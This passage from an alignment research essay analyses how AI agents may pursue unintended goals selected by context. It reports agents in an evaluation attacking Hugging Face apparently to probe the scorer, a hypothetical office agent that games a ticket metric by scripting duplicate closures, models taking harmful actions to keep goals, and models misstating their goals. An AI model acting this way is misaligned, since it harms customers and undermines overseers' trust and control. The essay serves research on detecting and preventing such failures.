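The context can therefore change which goal a model pursues even when its instructions stay the same, and it can also keep the model pursuing an old goal after the instructions change. In another test, the researchers changed the instructed goal from profit to lower emissions after 15 rounds. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version that reasons at length before acting usually switched. Reasoning didn't always help, since both versions had trouble carrying out the new goal after a temporary goal had ended.

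Some of this drift may come from carrying out the right goal badly. Many models spent new money on the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. GPT-5-mini did this less when the instructions stated explicitly that existing holdings counted too. An agent that knows its goal but carries it out badly makes the opposite mistake from the hybrid, which is good at reaching goals it should have dropped. The trading task also needs little planning, because the agent mainly has to recognize which stocks serve which goal. Menon and colleagues' results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of an inherited context varies a great deal between tasks.

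### Abilities that go unused

An agent that does poorly at its assigned task might have another goal, lack the ability, or fail to use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its abilities. For example, if a model can weigh a box accurately by measuring it several times, but measures each box only once when it has to find the heaviest of ten, it isn't fully using its ability. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Some apparent goal drift could be a shortfall of this kind, since a model that doesn't fully use its abilities toward one goal can look as if it is also pursuing another.

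*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of a language-model agent in altered environments. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult and tasks that required an intermediate goal, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior. The effect of these cues is closer to the maze network's response to nearby cheese, though a cue can distract an agent without becoming its goal.

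During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

### How the cases compare

The maze network gives the clearest evidence that the situation can select an unintended goal, but nobody has shown that the network plans. The Sokoban agent plans, but toward the intended goal. Language models can adopt a goal from their context, but the trading task hardly tests their planning.

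| System | Did competence survive the new situation? | Was the goal unintended? | Did features of the context select it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal networks and Director | Not shown | No; the designers left intermediate goals to the manager | Yes; the manager sets goals according to the situation |
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Yes | Not shown; it generally ran right |
| Keys-and-chests agent | Yes, at collecting keys | Yes | Partly; even pictures of keys could draw it |
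| Maze network | Yes | Yes, when it headed for the corner | Yes, in part; distances helped predict its choice |
| Sokoban agent | Yes, in the examples with changed walls | No | Not shown |
| Language models in the trading task | Partly; some knew the goal but carried it out badly | Yes, when they drifted | Yes, for models that continued earlier drift |
| Language-model agent with irrelevant cues | Yes, when the difficulty stayed the same | Not shown | Cues affected behavior, but perhaps not the goal |
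| Agents in the Hugging Face incident | Yes | Apparently | Not tested |

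## What the hybrid implies for AI risk and how to test for it

A system that combined the maze network's dependence on context with the Sokoban agent's planning could cause harm with considerable skill. The argument for expecting such a system has four premises:

1. The system plans well in many situations.
2. Features of the context select its goal because they went with reward in training. The system doesn't judge what the outcome is worth.
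3. In use, some contexts select a goal that nobody trained for.
4. The planner doesn't check the goal before working toward it.

If all four hold, the system will sometimes pursue an unintended goal competently.

Suppose a company trains an office agent to solve customers' problems. Each complaint has a ticket, and the training software lets the agent close a ticket only after solving the problem. The agent is therefore always rewarded for both together, and it learns to close tickets whenever it sees a queue of them. The company then moves the agent to a system in which anyone can close any ticket. When a fault fills the queue with complaints, the agent works out that it can mark the tickets as duplicates, writes a script to do so, and empties the queue in a minute without solving the customers' problems.

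### Why training might produce a planner

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain how training could produce a planner that nobody asked for. They call a trained system that itself searches for options scoring well on some objective a *mesa-optimizer*. Training can improve such a system's behavior in two ways. It can store a good response for each kind of task, or it can build a search that finds a response once the task arrives. Stored responses divide the training effort among all the kinds of task, while a search can serve every one of them. In their simple model, the total optimization applied to each task is

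(P − f(x))/N + x

where P is the total training effort, N is the number of kinds of task that need different responses, x is how much searching the system does on each task, and f(x) is the effort it takes to build a search of that strength.

As a made-up example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 kinds of task, the best x is 5, and search provides only 5 of about 1,003 units of optimization per task. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, and search provides 50 of 125 units, or 40%.

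Hubinger and colleagues point out that tasks can vary at one level and stay the same at another. They don't apply this to the choice of goals, but it suggests how training might produce the hybrid. If an office agent's tasks have only a few different goals but need new steps every time, training would favor a model that searches for the steps but looks up the goal from the context, since searching for the goal would work no better.

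This is a theoretical argument, and many trained agents still plan badly. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on finding their way across a 5-by-5 grid while seeing only the neighboring squares. The weakest model, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded on 12.6% of the maps, and the best, with 32 billion, succeeded on 58.1%. Both often went back and forth between the same squares. These models are small by current standards, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were evidently much more capable.

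### One stable goal or many that depend on context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have proposed that people's values depend on context in much the way the risk argument requires. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner worked, describes their theory that values are influences on decisions, activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences *shards* and think that reward forms them. If a friend's smile is rewarding, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Unlike the hybrid's goals, several shards can shape one plan together.

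Turner has also argued that reward is not the optimization target. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and the trained agent need not want reward. The office agent could learn to close tickets without caring about reward. De Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in theories of natural agents, where reward is supposed to both provide simple signals for learning and be what the agent is trying to get. In the hybrid, reward only has to provide the learning signals.

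The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts Turner's view with that of the writer gwern, who thinks that many kinds of learning algorithms do make reward the target. Model-free training can produce a planner, as it did in Sokoban, and such a planner could in principle aim at reward. Turner moved partway toward gwern's view in 2025, when he accepted that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it.

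Hubinger and colleagues consider a different possibility, that training gives the system a single objective of its own. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When it later meets blue doors and other red objects, it may reliably head for whatever is red. This goal would be unintended, but the context wouldn't have selected it, because the agent would seek red things everywhere. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They call this reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having such an objective.

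The two views imply different dangers. An agent with one stable objective can work toward it across many situations and wait for a good opportunity, while an agent whose goals depend on context may act harmfully in one situation and stop in the next.

Designers can't tell from behavior in training which kind of agent they have. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on how training shapes AI motives, describes several motives that would all lead to the most rewarded behavior. One agent might want reward itself, another might want influence for some long-term purpose, and a third might have a "kludge", a collection of narrow aims that happened to coincide with reward. The hybrid's goal selector is closest to the kludge. The post argues that an agent with a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, which is an objection to the risk argument.

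The objection is convincing if each narrow goal comes with its own stored behavior. But in the hybrid, all the goals share one planner, so a crude goal could still lead to a new and effective strategy, like the script that marks tickets as duplicates. The objection is harder to answer for projects that take months, because narrow goals would have to keep the agent on the same plan through many different contexts.

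Some evidence suggests that language models have consistent preferences over outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a test with 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the better final state 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If a model's preferences between starting states depend on where they lead, a single value function should fit its preferences over all four states. The fit improved as models became more capable.

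These preferences were over described situations, and a model that ranks outcomes sensibly in a questionnaire might still take its goal from the context when it carries out a task. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compares the two settings by giving models matching items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks. The same model showed very different value priorities in the two formats. This is evidence that a model's priorities depend on context, but it doesn't show that past reward caused the difference.

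### Contexts that nobody trained for

Changes in the environment gave the CoinRun and maze agents unintended goals, but each had learned everything from one narrow game. Language models have learned associations from a vast amount of text, which could make unintended goals either more or less likely.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives a small example of how such associations might cause trouble. It tested an agent in one grid that had a key but no door to unlock, and in another where one of two equally good routes to the destination passed a useless key. The keys systematically influenced the agent. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competed with its instructions. Because the two routes were equally good, a preference for the one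 with the key doesn't by itself show that the agent would sacrifice its assigned goal.

The essay *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* gives a reason to be more optimistic. Language models learn early what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty", which makes these concepts more likely to structure their motives. The office agent already has the concept of helping customers and could learn it as a goal, whereas the CoinRun agent started with no concept of a coin. The essay accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

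### Whether reasoning can veto a goal

A model that reasons before acting could notice that closing unsolved tickets helps nobody. The post on behavioral selection suggests that reflection may turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. But reflection can stop a bad goal only if the model thinks about the goal itself and acts on its conclusion. The context that selected the goal can also direct the reasoning, so the office agent might think carefully about how to close the tickets without considering whether it should.

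Some evidence suggests that models can weigh an assigned goal against the harm needed to reach it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model compare pairs of goals by importance and pairs of harmful actions by severity. They then gave it conflicts in which it could keep a goal only by doing harm. Adding the effects of the resulting importance and severity scores on a log-odds scale explained more than half of the variation in conflicts not used in the fit. For instance, if the model has a 27% chance of choosing harm, a goal important enough to add 1 to the log-odds would raise that chance to 50%, and a more severe harm would lower it.

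A planner that never checked its goal against anything would ignore the severity of the harm, so this result counts against the strictest form of the risk argument. But the check concerns how harmful the means are. An office agent might refuse to delete a customer's records to close a ticket, yet still close the ticket when doing so seems harmless. Jaipersaud and Creager, who studied only one model, also found that harmful actions became more common when the model had to respond with a tool call instead of free text, so a check that works in conversation may be weaker in an agent.

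A model may choose a worse action even when its internal activations contain information about which action is best. Luo and colleagues trained a simple readout to predict the best available action from a model's activations. In the grid task, the readout identified the best action while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of the situations, depending on the model. The model chose the best action while the readout missed it in less than 2%. In a simulated web shop, the figures were about 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

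The researchers then learned how a model's activations normally differ between better and worse actions, and added these differences to its activations while it was choosing. They used the readout to determine when to do this, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average score in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. These action values concern the means to a fixed goal. Extending the result to goals is speculative, but a similar gap could let a model pursue a goal it represents as worthless.

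Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model reconsider its goal either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 trials, the player picked one of six potions and tried to find its recipe. People gradually explored and learned to make different potions, although nobody paid them extra for doing so. Most models either kept making one potion they had mastered or did surprisingly badly, and asking them to reason step by step made only a limited difference. The experiment doesn't show that the models had goal habits, because repeating a success isn't a mistake when its value hasn't changed.

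Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopt a new goal when Menon and colleagues changed its instructions. The office agent has a harder task, because nobody has told it that closing tickets is no longer useful.

### How long an unintended goal lasts

A goal that depends on context should lapse when the context changes. If seeing the queue makes the office agent want to close tickets, it should stop wanting to once it turns to the accounts. This limits the harm from any one mistake and makes long, coordinated projects less likely.

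Long tasks and stored notes weaken this protection. An agent that works on the same queue all day keeps seeing the cue. If it also writes "priority: clear the queue" in notes that it reads before every task, the goal can return after the queue has gone. Suppose an unusual context triggers the goal in 2% of tasks. Without notes, only those tasks are affected. If the agent writes the goal down the first time and never deletes it, the chance that it has the goal after 50 tasks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The experiments in which models continued another agent's drift suggest that a record can have this effect, though those records contained many past trades rather than one note. However, the company can read and correct the notes.

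The person in the earlier example gave up a goal after four disappointing pursuits because each one lowered the goal's cached value. Notes aside, a deployed model usually can't learn this way because its weights are fixed, which amounts to a learning rate of zero. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that once training ends, a system's output no longer depends on the objective its designers used to train it.

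The model can still adjust within its context. After reading four angry replies, the office agent may stop closing tickets for the rest of the conversation. But the next conversation starts from the same weights, so the habit returns. If the company starts 100 conversations a day and the agent makes four mistakes in each before it stops, it makes 400 mistakes a day, while a person with the same habit would make four in total. But the company can correct every copy at once by retraining the model.

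It isn't clear whether a model can build up anything like a cached value within a single conversation. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment that could help answer this. A model would explore a maze containing "Gold" and "Mold". After each choice, researchers would shift its activations along a direction associated with things going well or badly, rewarding Gold and punishing Mold. They would then stop the shifts and test whether the model still preferred Gold. Next, they would reward Mold and punish Gold, then test again without the shifts. If the preference outlasted the shifts and later reversed, this would show that the model had learned from them within the conversation. But the model might be remembering particular events rather than keeping a running value. Working memory creates the same ambiguity in experiments on people.

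The difference between people and deployed models may shrink. The post on behavioral selection predicts that AI motives will change during use as systems gain better memory and continual learning. But later reward helps only if it measures what the designers want. If the company counts closed tickets as successes, further learning will strengthen the office agent's mistake.

### A two-by-two test

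Researchers can test whether an AI system has the hybrid's structure by changing either what a goal is worth or which means work, then measuring how quickly the system adjusts. The office agent's instructions should ask it to help customers without mentioning closed tickets, so that if it closes them, it isn't just following instructions. Before it starts work, the agent reads a short memo.

One version of the memo says that engineers are using open tickets to trace a fault, and that closing a ticket removes it from their records. The agent can help by leaving the tickets open and adding details. Another version says that the usual button for closing tickets is broken but a form on another page still works. A third includes both messages, and a fourth, for comparison, is about the office parking lot.

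| | The usual button works | Only the form works |
|---|---|---|
| Closing tickets still helps | Full planner and hybrid both use the button | Full planner and hybrid both find the form |
| Closing tickets now does harm | Full planner leaves tickets open; hybrid uses the button | Full planner leaves tickets open; hybrid finds the form and closes them |

The most revealing case changes both whether the agent should close the tickets and how it can close them. If the agent finds a new way to close tickets it should leave open, it can't just be repeating a stored routine.

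Researchers could record how many tickets the agent handles before it adjusts to each memo, and how often it adjusts on the first ticket. Suppose that over 100 runs with each memo, it adjusts on the first ticket in 90% of runs when the button breaks, but in only 30% when closing becomes harmful. That gap of 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, is the pattern the hybrid predicts. An agent that adjusts at once to both memos shows no sign of the hybrid in this context. An agent that adjusts to neither may be following a routine or ignoring the memos. If it quickly stops closing tickets once they become harmful to close, but can't work around a broken button, it judges its goal well and plans badly.

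The researchers should then repeat the test in new conversations. A person would probably adjust faster by the twentieth round, but an agent with fixed weights and no notes should be as slow as it was in the first.

Researchers can test whether reward created the goal by training two copies of the agent with different reward histories, which is hardly possible with people. One copy earns reward for closing tickets when it sees a queue, and the other for adding details to them. If only the first copy keeps closing tickets after the memo about the fault, its reward history must have contributed to the goal.

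The same results could have several other explanations. The agent might recognize that it is in a test and behave more carefully than usual, which would make a hybrid look like a full planner. A memo about hidden harm looks more like a test of good behavior than a memo about a broken button does, so this extra care could distort one comparison more than the other. It would help to place the memos among real office records and to check whether agents that mention a test in their reasoning behave differently.

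The agent might also distrust the memo about harm, or fail to work out what follows from it. Both memos should come from the same sender and require about the same amount of inference. Researchers can ask separate copies of the agent what the memo implies for its work, because asking the tested copy might prompt it to reconsider. They should also start each run without a record of earlier closures, so that the agent has no pattern to continue.

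The agent may still have the goal even if it rarely closes tickets. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into how often the model reaches a decision and how often that decision is harmful. If the office agent wrongly closes tickets in 10% of runs, it may have faced the choice in every run and closed them in 10%, or faced it in only 20% of runs and closed them in half of those. In their most realistic tests, low rates of harm were mostly due to runs that never reached a decision.

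### Remedies for the goal selector and the planner

Designers can change how the system selects goals by varying its training. Varying the coin's position helped the CoinRun agent, and the office agent could practice on queues in which closing a ticket sometimes leaves the problem unsolved. Training could also include memos like those in the test, so that looking up the goal from the cue would no longer earn the most reward. But an agent that learns to judge outcomes for itself may judge them by the wrong standard. It would then have a single objective that differs from the one its designers intended, which is the problem Hubinger and colleagues describe.

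Companies can also manage the context by stating the goal clearly, deleting old records and correcting the agent's notes. Training a model to prioritize its original instructions over later messages may not be enough. When Menon and colleagues had a user message contradict the assigned goal, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept to that goal in every run, and Qwen3-235B was the next most consistent. But when another agent had already drifted from its goal, Qwen3-235B readily continued the drift.

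Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when they take little to satisfy, so that the system has less reason to get around its developers' control. It compares such preferences to hunger, which is relatively cheap to satisfy today. This should work for an agent that judges what another success would be worth. It might fail for the hybrid, which would keep closing tickets whenever it saw a queue, however many it had already closed. Satisfying the preference would help only if the goal selector had learned different values for the satisfied and unsatisfied states, just as a person can learn not to go to the café when full.

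Other remedies limit the planner. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training systems on narrow tasks, perhaps by building many specialized services instead of one general agent. They also expect penalizing long computations to favor stored responses over search. A company can also restrict the agent's tools, for example by blocking it from running scripts on the ticket system. These limits reduce the damage from any unintended goal, including one nobody has foreseen, but they also make the agent worse at its intended work.

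A company could also add the check that the hybrid lacks by having a second model or a person compare the office agent's proposed goal with the company's purpose before the agent starts on a plan. The reviewer should see the likely consequences for customers but not the queue itself, since a second model with similar training might respond to the same cue. This check would leave the agent's planning intact but cause a delay whenever the agent takes up a new goal. It would also depend on the agent reporting its goal accurately, which a company can't assume, since some models named the right goal while trading for another.
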